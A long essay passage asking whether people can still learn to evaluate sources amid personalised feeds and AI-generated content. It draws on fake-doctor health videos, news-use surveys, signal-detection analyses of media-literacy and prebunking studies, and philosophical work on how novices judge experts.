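# Can people still learn to evaluate sources when their information is personalised and synthetic?

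## The question and the argument for a pessimistic answer

Source evaluation is the skill of judging how far a source's claims deserve belief. People need it because they learn most of what they know from others, including how far away the Moon is and whether a drug works. Schools and libraries have taught the skill for decades, mostly assuming that many people read the same newspapers and pages and that humans wrote them. Neither assumption is safe now, because social media feeds and AI answers differ from one user to the next, and AI models produce a good deal of what appears in them. This raises the question of whether people can still learn to tell good sources from bad, and there is a serious argument that they cannot.

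*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking outlet Maldita.es, gives an example of the difficulty. In a Facebook video with more than 19,000 views, a character called Dr Alejandro Gómez tells viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells. Anyone who comments "NATURAL" is supposed to get an ebook, and many viewers have commented it. One thanked the doctor for his advice. Maldita.es found no evidence that any fruit starves or cures cancer, or that the doctor exists. Google's Gemini chatbot detected SynthID, a digital watermark for the output of Google's AI tools, in the video. The profile is one of 232 Facebook accounts and pages that Maldita.es identified as spreading supposed health advice and steering people towards supplements, guides and books. Together they have more than 81.5 million followers.

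Suppose a woman whose father has cancer comes across this video. Facebook's ranking software put it in her feed because she has been reading about diet and tumours. Her sister, who reads about other things, never sees it. The woman cannot tell whether the man on the screen is real, so she asks a chatbot whether fruit can starve a tumour and gets a fluent paragraph with some links. Now she has to decide how far to trust the doctor, the chatbot and the linked pages. Asking a chatbot for this kind of help is fairly common among people who use one for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 33% of them, across 45 markets, ask it to assess how reliable a news source is.

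### What it means to evaluate a source

A source is the person, outlet, website, account or AI system that a claim comes from. A claim can have several sources. The claim about the four fruits comes from both an invented doctor and whoever runs the account, and if a chatbot repeated it, the chatbot would be another source.

Reliability is how closely a source's reports track the truth, which is a stricter standard than being right most of the time. A forecaster who announces every morning that there will be no earthquake today is nearly always right and no use to anyone, because the forecast would be the same on the day of an earthquake. One way to make the idea exact is to compare two probabilities:

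P(the source makes the claim, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the source makes the claim, if the claim is false)

If a doctor tells 90 of every 100 infected patients that they have an infection, and wrongly tells 10 of every 100 uninfected patients the same thing, the ratio of these rates is 9, and the doctor's word should multiply a patient's odds of infection by nine. A patient who had put the chance of infection at 25% should now put it at 75%. Someone who makes money from an ebook about cancer-starving fruit has a reason to claim that the fruit starves cancer whether or not it does. If they would make the claim equally readily either way, the ratio is 1, and hearing it should not change the listener's opinion. The ratio can also change with the subject, since a newspaper may be excellent on football and poor on nutrition.

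Researchers have studied the ability to judge such things under many names, including information literacy, news literacy and digital literacy. Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience to Misinformation*, set out to build a single measure and found 74 empirical studies with relevant scales. They separate knowledge, such as how newsrooms produce stories, from skill in evaluating and verifying what one reads. The distinction matters because a person can know a great deal about the media and still believe Dr Gómez. However, they measure this skill by asking people to rate themselves.

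There are four main ways to judge a source, and most people mix them without noticing.

People can judge how plausible the content is by how well it fits with what they already believe. A viewer who knows that healthy cells and tumours draw on the same blood supply may wonder how a fruit could starve only the tumour. This check is only as reliable as the viewer's existing beliefs. In the early 1980s, most doctors found it implausible that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and they were wrong.

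They can also judge a source by how it looks and sounds. Some of the characters that Maldita.es found wear white coats, carry stethoscopes or take somebody's blood pressure. Pearson (2026), in *Gen Z seems to appreciate TikTok doctors more*, writes that a polished look, medical props and a caring manner will probably win a health influencer plenty of leeway. On a website, the equivalents are a clean layout and correct spelling.

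A source's track record is how its earlier claims turned out. A patient whose doctor has made mostly correct diagnoses over ten years has good grounds for believing the next one. People can easily mistake familiarity for a track record. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) points out that influencers can seem familiar and sincere. A follower may have watched a hundred of their videos without ever learning whether the advice worked. Someone can also exploit another person's track record by impersonating them. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes supplement adverts that use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) of academics and the late British television doctor Michael Mosley.

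Finally, people can go by what others say about the source. The woman in the example could look for Dr Gómez in a medical register, or ask her father's oncologist about the fruit. Lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about whoever is behind it, is a disciplined way of doing this. Reading the comments under the video, where she would find a stranger thanking the doctor, is a much weaker way.

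### Personalised and synthetic

Content is personalised when a system uses data about a user to select or write it for that user. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model produced. Either can occur without the other, and they cause different problems, though people often complain about them together.

A feed can be thoroughly personalised and contain nothing synthetic. Facebook may show one user a newspaper's report on a strike and another a broadcaster's report on a flood, both produced by journalists. This is an ordinary case. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), people who go to social media and video networks for news often go there to get it from established providers.

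Synthetic content can also reach people a platform knows almost nothing about. Nearly 60% of the videos that TikTok shows to new users are "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated material, according to a study cited in The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. A list of the most-viewed videos is not personalised either, since it is the same for everybody. *Grandma, do you watch health YouTube?* (Kim, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports figures from a South Korean public health agency on the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026. Of these, 42 used AI, and 24 of the 42 featured fake doctors or other fake experts. Real experts appeared in six.

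When a chatbot remembers a user's earlier questions about her father's illness and tailors its answer to them, the answer is both personalised and synthetic. A printed newspaper written by reporters is neither. Chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so two people who type the same question can get different wording even when the system has no data on either of them, though this is not strictly personalisation.

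### How many people get their news this way

Feeds are already a main route to news, but few people use AI chatbots for it. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in 48 markets and found that 54% used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. 2026 was the first year in which social media and video networks led. They were the only source of news for 12% of respondents, twice the share in 2020. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% of people called AI their main source.

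The American figures are somewhat higher. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults in late August 2026. In the same survey, 15% got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, *News Platform Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Reuters Institute's June report found no increase in the United States. Both may well be right, because the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use, while Pew asked about use "at least sometimes" and did its survey later.

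Survey results depend heavily on wording when a habit is this new. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) analysed an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, about two in ten of whom had got political information from an AI chatbot in the past week. That is about double Pew's 2025 figure for news, but only 33% of those people chose finding information about politics when asked what they had used chatbots for. Many of the rest had presumably come across politics while doing something else.

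All of these figures count people, so somebody who saw one headline on Instagram counts the same as somebody who scrolled for four hours. The figures also don't measure how much of what either person saw was synthetic.

### The argument

Commentators tend to raise their worries about this situation one at a time. Put together, they make an argument with six premises.

1. Learning which sources are reliable requires something that the learner already trusts, to check them against.
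2. Personalisation removes the shared experience that people could compare.
3. Synthetic content makes appearance uninformative.
4. Synthetic content also contaminates the pages that people use for checking.
5. Lessons are too weak to outweigh daily exposure.
6. AI systems that check for people do not teach them to check.

Conclusion: people can no longer learn to evaluate sources.

People can learn which sources to trust only if they already trust something. A person with no opinion about any source may hear from one that the fruit cures cancer and from another that it does not. Nothing in the two reports shows which to believe. To learn anything about the sources, this person needs some further standard, such as a doctor they trust or a result they can see for themselves. Each of the four ways of judging sources also depends on such a standard. Plausibility depends on beliefs that mostly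 came from other people, a track record is useful only once someone finds out how the claims turned out, and a recommendation is only as reliable as the person who gives it. A white coat helps only those who have learned that real doctors tend to wear one.

Shared experience might provide such a standard. When a whole town watched the same evening bulletin, people who worked at the local factory could point out a mistake about it to everyone else, and they all learned a little about how reliable the bulletin was. The woman with the fruit video has nobody to do this for her, because her sister never saw it. Chatbots may reduce shared experience further, since each answer can go to a single reader. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that hyper-personalised content could splinter public discussion, but it also says that chatbots can expose people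 to a wider range of views.

The premise about appearance rests on a fall in production costs. Filming in a consulting room with medical equipment used to take money and some access to a clinic. Honest doctors had both more often than frauds did, so a clinical setting was weak evidence that the speaker was a doctor. Generating the same scene now costs very little. If frauds can look like doctors as easily as doctors can, the two are equally likely to appear in a white coat (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the coat is no longer evidence that the speaker is a doctor.

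A careful person would respond by checking other sources, but if the contamination premise is true, that may not help. If the search results are also synthetic, a second page may repeat the first, and a chatbot that draws on those pages may repeat them again. The Next Web reports that Hallam, a UK marketing agency, analysed 1,198 health videos on TikTok and found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed ones and 84% of those that came up in searches for "health tips". The 84% figure covers only one search phrase on one platform, and TikTok disputes the findings, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*.

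The last two premises concern remedies. Schools could teach source evaluation directly, but the pessimist replies that a course is short compared with the time people spend on their phones. The Reuters Institute puts smartphone use at four to five hours a day, or roughly 1,600 hours a year, and a ten-hour course is less than 1% of that. The comparison is crude, because much of the phone time goes on messages and games, but the pessimist's point is that people keep learning whom to believe from their feeds every day after the course ends.

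Alternatively, people could leave the checking to AI. But the woman may get an accurate answer about fruit and still be no better at judging the next video, just as a driver who follows a satnav may never learn the roads. She would also need some way to judge the chatbot, since it is a source too.

The pessimist denies that people whose information is personalised and synthetic can learn discernment, roughly the tendency to believe true items more readily than false ones, and still have it when their feed changes. They may still hold many true beliefs, since someone whose feed happens to carry good journalism will be well informed without any skill. The conclusion also allows that some people are affected more than others. A woman of sixty who learned to judge newspapers in the 1980s may keep that skill for life, while her grandson never gets the chance to develop it.

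## Discernment and distrust: what would count as having learned

A test of discernment has to measure the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. Studies of media-literacy lessons (any teaching meant to improve source evaluation, from a one-minute tip to a school course) have often measured only whether people believed fewer false items afterwards, which may not mean that anyone learned to tell good sources from bad. Someone who decides that everything online is a lie will not be fooled by Dr Gómez, but will also ignore a real oncologist who posts in the same feed.

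Counting correct answers does not fix the problem. As *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) explains, someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing. On a test with ten true headlines and ten false ones, each would get ten right.

### A worked example

Suppose the woman whose father has cancer takes an evening class on health misinformation. Before the class, she accepts 70% of the true claims she comes across and 40% of the false ones. Afterwards, she accepts 55% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones. Both rates have fallen by 15 points, so the gap between them is still 30 points. She has learned general distrust, meaning a lower readiness to believe any claim, true or false. If the teacher tests her only on false claims, the class will look like a success.

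How much harm this does depends on what she reads. If 95 of every 100 claims that reach her are true, she used to believe 66.5 of the true ones and 2 of the 5 false ones. Now she believes 52.25 true claims and 1.25 false ones. The class has deprived her of about 14 true beliefs and prevented less than one false one.

A better class might have taken her to 72% and 25%. She would then reject false claims just as often, but accept slightly more true ones than she did at the start.

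| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap | d′ (explained below) | True beliefs, from 95 true claims | False beliefs, from 5 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | 66.5 | 2 |
| After a class that teaches distrust | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 0.80 | 52.25 | 1.25 |
| After a class that teaches discernment | 72% | 25% | 47 points | 1.26 | 68.4 | 1.25 |

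The better class would help her whatever she read, because it improves her judgement of both true and false claims. The value of a class in distrust depends on how many of the claims that reach her are false. If half were false, she would lose 7.5 true beliefs per 100 claims and avoid 7.5 false ones. If 80 of the 100 were false, she would lose 3 and avoid 12, which many people would accept. Distrust can therefore be a sensible policy in a bad enough feed. However, it would start to harm her as soon as she moved to better sources, and the pessimist asks whether people can learn a skill that still helps them after such a move.

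### Separating skill from caution

The gap in percentage points is easy to understand but can mislead when people are very cautious. If the woman became so suspicious that she accepted only 20% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the gap would shrink to 15 points, as though she had lost half her skill. To separate skill from caution, researchers use signal detection theory, which Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as a plane will catch all the planes, and would look excellent if only those were counted, but will also raise many false alarms.

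Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how the theory applies to news. Every headline seems more or less true to a reader. True headlines seem truer on average than false ones, but the two sets overlap, and can be pictured as two bell curves. The reader sets a threshold and accepts any headline that seems at least that true. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it is zero for a reader who cannot tell true from false. Response bias is the tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. In the simplest case, it depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

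d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Before the class, 70% of true claims and 40% of false claims cleared the woman's threshold. The threshold was therefore 0.52 standard deviations below the centre of the true curve and 0.25 above the centre of the false curve, so the distance between the centres, d′, was about 0.78. After the class in distrust, the threshold is 0.13 below the true centre and 0.67 above the false one, so d′ is 0.80. The distance between the centres has hardly changed, but the threshold has risen by about 0.4. Even when only 20% of true claims and 5% of false claims clear the threshold, d′ is still 0.80.

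This calculation assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not be true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham prefer receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which does not require this assumption. If people rate headlines from one to seven, for example, a researcher can treat each point as a possible threshold and plot the share of true items rated above it against the share of false items rated above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

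A person may also have more than one threshold. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever suits one's own views, as a separate factor. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles, shows this bias clearly. People were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but there was no evidence that they were worse at telling true from false in such news.

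### When falsehoods are rare

In 2022, Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that raising trust in reliable news can matter more than lowering belief in falsehoods, because most people come across few falsehoods. In the woman's case, for example, 5 of every 100 claims are false, and a class that stopped her from believing any of them would prevent 2 false beliefs. Raising her acceptance of true claims from 70% to just over 72% would add 2 true beliefs.

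The argument depends heavily on only 5% of claims being false. At that level, a one-point rise in belief in true claims is worth as much as a 19-point fall in belief in false ones. It would be worth a 4-point fall if a fifth of the claims were false, and only a 1-point fall if half were. We can also infer little from a low population average about somebody whose feed has filled up with miracle cures.

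The severity of each kind of mistake also matters. Counting beliefs one for one gives a missed report about a by-election the same weight as a belief that fruit can replace chemotherapy. With 95 true claims to 5 false ones, the class in distrust is worthwhile only if avoiding one false belief is worth more than holding 19 true ones, and for some medical claims it probably is. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

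Finally, the extra trust has to go to reliable sources. A campaign that made people more willing to believe everything would also make them more likely to believe Dr Gómez.

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis covers 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news (a difference of 1.12 standard deviations), and they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (0.32). Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from increasing acceptance of true news than from reducing belief in false news. Fact-checkers had already rejected the false items, though, and people may do worse on claims that are merely misleading or that nobody has checked.

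### The fear that lessons teach doubt

If distrust is so harmful, a lesson that teaches people to doubt could do damage. The technology scholar danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, gave this warning at an education conference in 2018. *You think you want media literacy, do you?* (boyd, 2018) describes media literacy as a form of critical thinking that asks people to doubt what they see. Many Americans already distrust the news media. If they are asked to look for who paid for a story and what it leaves out, they will find flaws, since every news organisation has some, and they may conclude that the media is lying. A teacher who takes away students' old assumptions without offering another way to make sense of the world leaves a gap that other people are often ready to fill.

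She gives examples of people who exploit the habit of questioning. The Russian state broadcaster RT ran advertisements under the slogan "question more", and in one it asked how reliable the evidence is that humans influence the climate. This would have sounded like good classroom advice to anyone not already confident of the science. She also describes a white teenager in South Carolina who wanted to understand the news coverage of the killing of Trayvon Martin. He read Wikipedia, searched Google for a phrase he found there and arrived at a racist website. In 2015 he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

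These cases show that questioning can have terrible results, but not how often, and boyd does not say that the gunman had ever taken a media-literacy lesson. She is also tentative about remedies. She suggests that students study their own confirmation bias and why people with different worldviews interpret the same item differently. She does not think teaching people to assess sources is the way forward. Joho the Blog's *What’s missing from media literacy?* (2021) takes up her point that learning how to disbelieve is not enough.

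Many educators objected. BlogWalker, a teacher's blog, recorded surprise and dismay at boyd's "negative views on the value of teaching media literacy", and the education researcher Ioanna Noula wrote that boyd was mistaken. Boyd had so often heard the reply that what she had seen in schools was not media literacy that she included it in her talk. Telling a class to compare CNN with Fox, or to avoid Wikipedia and use Google, is a poor version of what the field wants. According to *Media education and the limits of literacy*, advocates of media literacy want students to vet claims and to make their own media refuting misinformation.

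The educators are right that bad lessons are not an argument against good ones. But boyd is worried about how lessons affect students, whatever their teachers intend. If she is right, students should believe true items less after a lesson, which researchers can test. The fiercest argument over the results has been about a game.

### The dispute over prebunking games

Prebunking means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. Supporters compare it to vaccination, and some call it inoculation. People see weakened examples of manipulative techniques, with explanations of why they mislead, and should then find the real thing easier to resist. The best-known attempt is the browser game Bad News. In an early experiment, people rated a set of tweets, played either Bad News or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. Playing Bad News lowered belief in the false tweets.

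That experiment used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, so a player who rejected everything would have been right about 18 of the 21. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC analysis to re-examine five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Where the true and false items were comparable, both games made players more likely to call any item false, but neither made them better at telling true from false.

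Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the tweet experiment with 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 353 participants. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, did not change. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one. One of the four teams found a slightly larger fall for false tweets, but the effect did not hold when the teams combined their data.

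Researchers behind the games responded partly by changing them. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players' discernment improved when the game included exercises that told them how they were doing. This is plausible, because players who hear only about the lies they missed will learn caution, but hearing about the truths they rejected as well gives them a reason to be less suspicious again.

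Wider reviews have been more favourable to prebunking. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that after prebunking, people rated misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20), whereas general distrust would have lowered both ratings. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) answer the critics most directly in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more suspicious overall.

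Having 33 experiments against a handful is not decisive because, as Stafford points out, all 33 came from the research group's own work. If the experiments shared a flaw, adding more of them would not remove it. For instance, he imagines that the false items might carry unrealistically clear signs of being false, so that people learn to spot those signs and little else. He also notes that a separate team, Hoes and colleagues, collected its own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. Even so, the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that prebunking works.

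Prebunking can probably improve discernment under some conditions, but the original game, without feedback, cannot be relied on to do so. A study by an independent laboratory using realistic items could settle more of this than another pooled analysis of the same group's experiments.

### Lessons that went each way

Short lists of tips have produced some of the clearer gains. Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, tested tips on a representative sample of adults in Slovakia, a highly polarised country, using real and fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The tips improved discernment by lowering trust in the fake news. The improvement remained after Lorko and colleagues accounted for people's analytic thinking, existing beliefs and trust in news sources. People who trusted established media were better at telling real from fake, while those who trusted alternative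 media were worse, which suggests that distrust is not in itself a sign of sophistication.

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), an earlier trial of tips in the United States and India, found that belief fell for both mainstream and false headlines, but fell more for the false ones. So discernment and general distrust can rise together, and greater discernment does not guarantee that people end up better informed. If the woman's class had lowered her belief in true claims from 70% to 66% and in false claims from 40% to 20%, her d′ would have risen from 0.78 to about 1.25. But with 95 true claims and 5 false ones, she would have lost nearly four true beliefs to avoid one false one.

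*Don't tell me how to fact-check; show me, and let me try!* (Nygren and Axelsson, 2026) compared ways of teaching 859 sixth-graders in Sweden to check facts, as part of a media-literacy programme run by public broadcasters. Video tutorials that demonstrated checking in a realistic setting worked better than a professional fact-checker's explanation or animations of online checking. Practice and feedback also helped. But the effects on pupils' attitudes to credible news sources were mixed, and Nygren and Axelsson conclude that such lessons need to build trust in sources as well as the ability to check them.

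The clearest case of a lesson that taught distrust is a study of 2,288 students in northern Italy, tested in their own classrooms (Martini, Floris and colleagues, *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, 2025). Each treatment group watched a video of about 20 minutes on fact-checkers' techniques, cognitive biases or the tricks of misinformation (the inoculation approach), then judged three Instagram posts about science. A control group judged posts before seeing any video. None of the videos improved accuracy overall. The inoculation video made students better at rejecting invalid posts but worse at accepting valid ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

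The students were suspicious to begin with. Those in the control group accepted only 32% of the valid posts and 23% of the invalid ones, a gap of 9 points in the terms of the worked example. Teenagers like these would gain far more from learning to recognise sound science on Instagram than from being taught to doubt.

Inoculation teaches doubt, but in schools it does not always destroy trust. In *Bad News in the civics classroom*, Axelsson, Nygren and colleagues had 516 Swedish upper-secondary students play the game Bad News. The students got better at spotting manipulative techniques, and their attitudes to credible news became more positive. However, spotting a technique is a narrower skill than judging whether a post is true, since an honest charity may write emotively and a fraud may write in a flat, scholarly tone.

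### What a good test measures

A good test includes true and false items of about equal difficulty. If the true items are so obvious that everyone accepts them before and after the lesson, a rise in caution will show up only on the false ones and will look like discernment. The proportion of true to false items also matters. Participants in the Canadian experiment were cautious before they played anything, and Graham and colleagues suggest that this may have been justified, since three-quarters of the tweets were false. Ideally, researchers would report acceptance of true and false items separately, so that readers can work out how the lesson would affect someone whose feed contains far fewer falsehoods.

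The items should also cover topics that the lesson never mentioned. The Canadian participants rated the same tweets before and after playing, which is a reasonable way to detect a change in caution but gives little evidence of how they would judge new material. A student who has learned that one website is unreliable may do well on a test about that website and still not know how to evaluate another. Performance on familiar examples is a particularly weak guide to that ability when fraudsters can easily generate new characters and claims.

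Any gains from teaching may also be short-lived. In *Rhyme or reason*, an experiment published in 2025, people who learned a simple rule of thumb for judging news did better than those who had a traditional lesson or none, but only immediately afterwards. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a longer-term study of 459 Swedish upper-secondary students that compared three kinds of short teaching, including Bad News. None had a lasting effect on students' ability to tell credible from misleading news.

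It is hardest to find out what people do when nobody is testing them. Asking people whether a headline is accurate prompts them to think about accuracy, which a feed does not do. Pfänder and Altay (2024) acknowledge that people who can identify false news when asked may not always use the ability outside an experiment. In the Swedish study, *Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Misinformation Interventions in Upper Secondary Education*, students reported no more use of digital checking tools three months after the teaching than before it. Self-reports are a rough measure, since people forget what they did and like to look diligent. A stronger test would record, with students' consent, which claims they stopped to check on their own phones and which they went on to believe.

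## Prior trust: what a learner must already believe

A teacher who recommends looking doctors up in a medical register relies on the class trusting the register, or at least the teacher. The pessimist's first premise is that all learning about sources depends on prior trust of this kind, because people use what they already trust as the standard for judging new sources. That might be a parent, a newspaper, their own eyesight or their sense of what is plausible. The premise is nearly right, but it supports the pessimist's conclusion only if people have no such standard or a bad one.

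### How a novice can choose between experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She cannot check their claims against her own opinions, because she has none on the subject, or none she would rely on. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but this doesn't help her, since she cannot believe both experts. John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, and he lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

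A novice can judge experts partly by how well they argue. She usually can't tell whether their technical claims are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can also give quick, smooth answers. Such evidence is scarce in a feed, where one-minute videos from one side are much more common than long debates.

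A novice could also count how many other experts agree with each side. This helps only if those experts would have noticed a mistake. Suppose a second doctor endorses 80% of what the first one says, whether it is right or wrong. The second doctor's agreement adds nothing, because it is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1). For the same reason, a guru and a thousand devoted followers count as one opinion. A novice may reasonably expect scientists to be partly independent because they criticise each other. But when experts are split fairly evenly, Goldman thinks the novice will often have no good reason to side with the larger group, because the smaller one may be more reliable or more independent.

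Credentials are easier to obtain. Goldman treats degrees and licences as a record of what other experts thought of a person.

Interests are often easy to discover too, like the ebook in Dr Gómez's case. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

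Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can sometimes tell which of an expert's past answers were right, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people now can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repaired car starts. A mechanic who repeatedly gets cars to start, when there were many possible things to try, is probably not guessing. Once people have verified a few experts in this way, they can give some credit to those whom these experts train or recommend.

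However, a novice only occasionally knows the track records of the experts in front of her. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look them up. The woman whose father has cancer could check the experts' credentials and interests within a few minutes, but she would struggle to judge their arguments or whether the people who agree with them reached their views independently.

### Levy's objection

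Levy (2024) accepts in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that all five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them. He argues that people can use this evidence only to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. If someone trusts the wrong institutions to begin with, checking credentials will lead her to the wrong experts.

He gives examples from long-running disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of those who cast doubt on established science. Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines point to the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. When climate scientists agree, their opponents call it groupthink. To reject that charge on her own judgement, a novice would have to know how much scientists in each field should rely on colleagues in other fields, which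 takes expertise. Even a track record can be hard to interpret. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed them. Similarly, if the woman's father ate the four fruits during chemotherapy and his tumour shrank, she would struggle to tell whether the fruits had helped.

Levy also describes what he calls epistemic pollution, which includes imitating the signs people use to recognise expertise. Opponents of mainstream climate science set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports copied the format of the UN Intergovernmental Panel's reports. Drug companies worked with the scientific publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals.

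Pollution of this kind can mislead somebody who reasons well. Suppose 80% of effective treatments and 10% of useless ones have a supportive paper in what looks like a medical journal. Such a paper should multiply the odds that a treatment works by eight, so a reader who thought the chance was 25% should raise it to 73%. If fake journals increase the figure for useless treatments to 40%, the paper should only double the odds, and she should raise her estimate only to 40%. A reader who hasn't heard about the fake journals will still arrive at 73%, by the same reasoning as before. If she has heard about them but can't tell which journals are fake, she will have to trust the real ones less too.

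Levy concludes that bad beliefs often come from rational responses to misleading evidence, and that cleaning up the information environment matters more than training individuals. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, agree that the social environment is important, but argue that deferring to others is an active process. If so, people may be able to learn to do it better. Other critics doubt that automatic deference is rational, or think that individuals can do more to clean up their own surroundings. Someone also has to decide which sources are misleading, and they cannot do that by deferring uncritically. In *Response to Commentators*, Levy still holds that the formation of bad beliefs is largely rational, but acknowledges gaps and unanswered questions.

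His argument is strongest for the disputes he discusses, in which one side has money, real scientists and years of practice. He points out that disputes tend not to last when an obvious track record could settle them. The disputes that remain therefore make novices look more helpless than they usually are. Dr Gómez has no such resources, and searching a medical register would probably expose him. The woman would have to trust the register, as the first premise says, but many people already do.

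### Where the first standard comes from

If people can only extend trust they already have, they must have got it from somewhere. Experiments with young children partly explain where. In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two people naming familiar objects. One named them correctly and the other made mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. Both then gave names for an object the children had never seen. Children who could say which person had been wrong tended to accept the name given by the other person.

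In a 2007 study, Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues, including Koenig and Harris, varied how many mistakes two people made. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate person only if that person had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds seemed to keep a rough count of mistakes, since they preferred someone who had been right 75% of the time to someone who had been right 25% of the time.

Children also weigh accuracy against familiarity. In a 2009 study by Kathleen Corriveau and Harris, children aged three to five at first trusted a familiar teacher over an unfamiliar one. They then saw one teacher misname ordinary objects. This made little difference to the three-year-olds, but older children lost some of their trust in a familiar teacher who made mistakes, and the five-year-olds lost the most.

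The children could do all this because they already knew the word "ball". They had learned it from other people, so they seem to have needed some earlier reason to trust what people say. Goldman suggests where that reason might come from. A small child sees a cat, sees that her mother is looking at it, and hears her mother talk about it. After many such occasions, the child has evidence that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this explanation, because babies may have to assume this about people to learn what words mean at all.

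So children acquire a usable standard very early, and they use it to judge new sources without being taught to. But the experimenters made this easy by having the two speakers sit side by side, discuss the same objects and make mistakes that any four-year-old could spot. Someone reading a newspaper report on the effects of a tax cut has none of these advantages.

### A model in which nobody learns the answer

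*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models the hard case, in which a person must judge a source without ever finding out the true answers. She faces a long series of questions, such as how well masks stop a disease from spreading or how much fraud there was in an election. On each question, she hears a report from the source and has her own view, based on reasoning or direct experience. She judges the source by how closely its reports agree with her views over many questions.

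The model describes her and the source with four correlations. A correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a perfect match in reverse.

- α is the source's accuracy, or how closely its reports follow the truth.
- β is the source's bias, or how closely its reports follow the answers that one political side prefers, apart from any truth in them. It is positive for a slant towards one side and negative for a slant towards the other.
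- a is the accuracy of the person's own reasoning.
- b is the bias of the person's own reasoning.

In the main version of the model, neither side's preferred answers are closer to the truth on average. The source and the person may then agree because both partly follow the truth, which contributes aα to the correlation between them, or because both lean the same way, which contributes bβ.

agreement = aα + bβ

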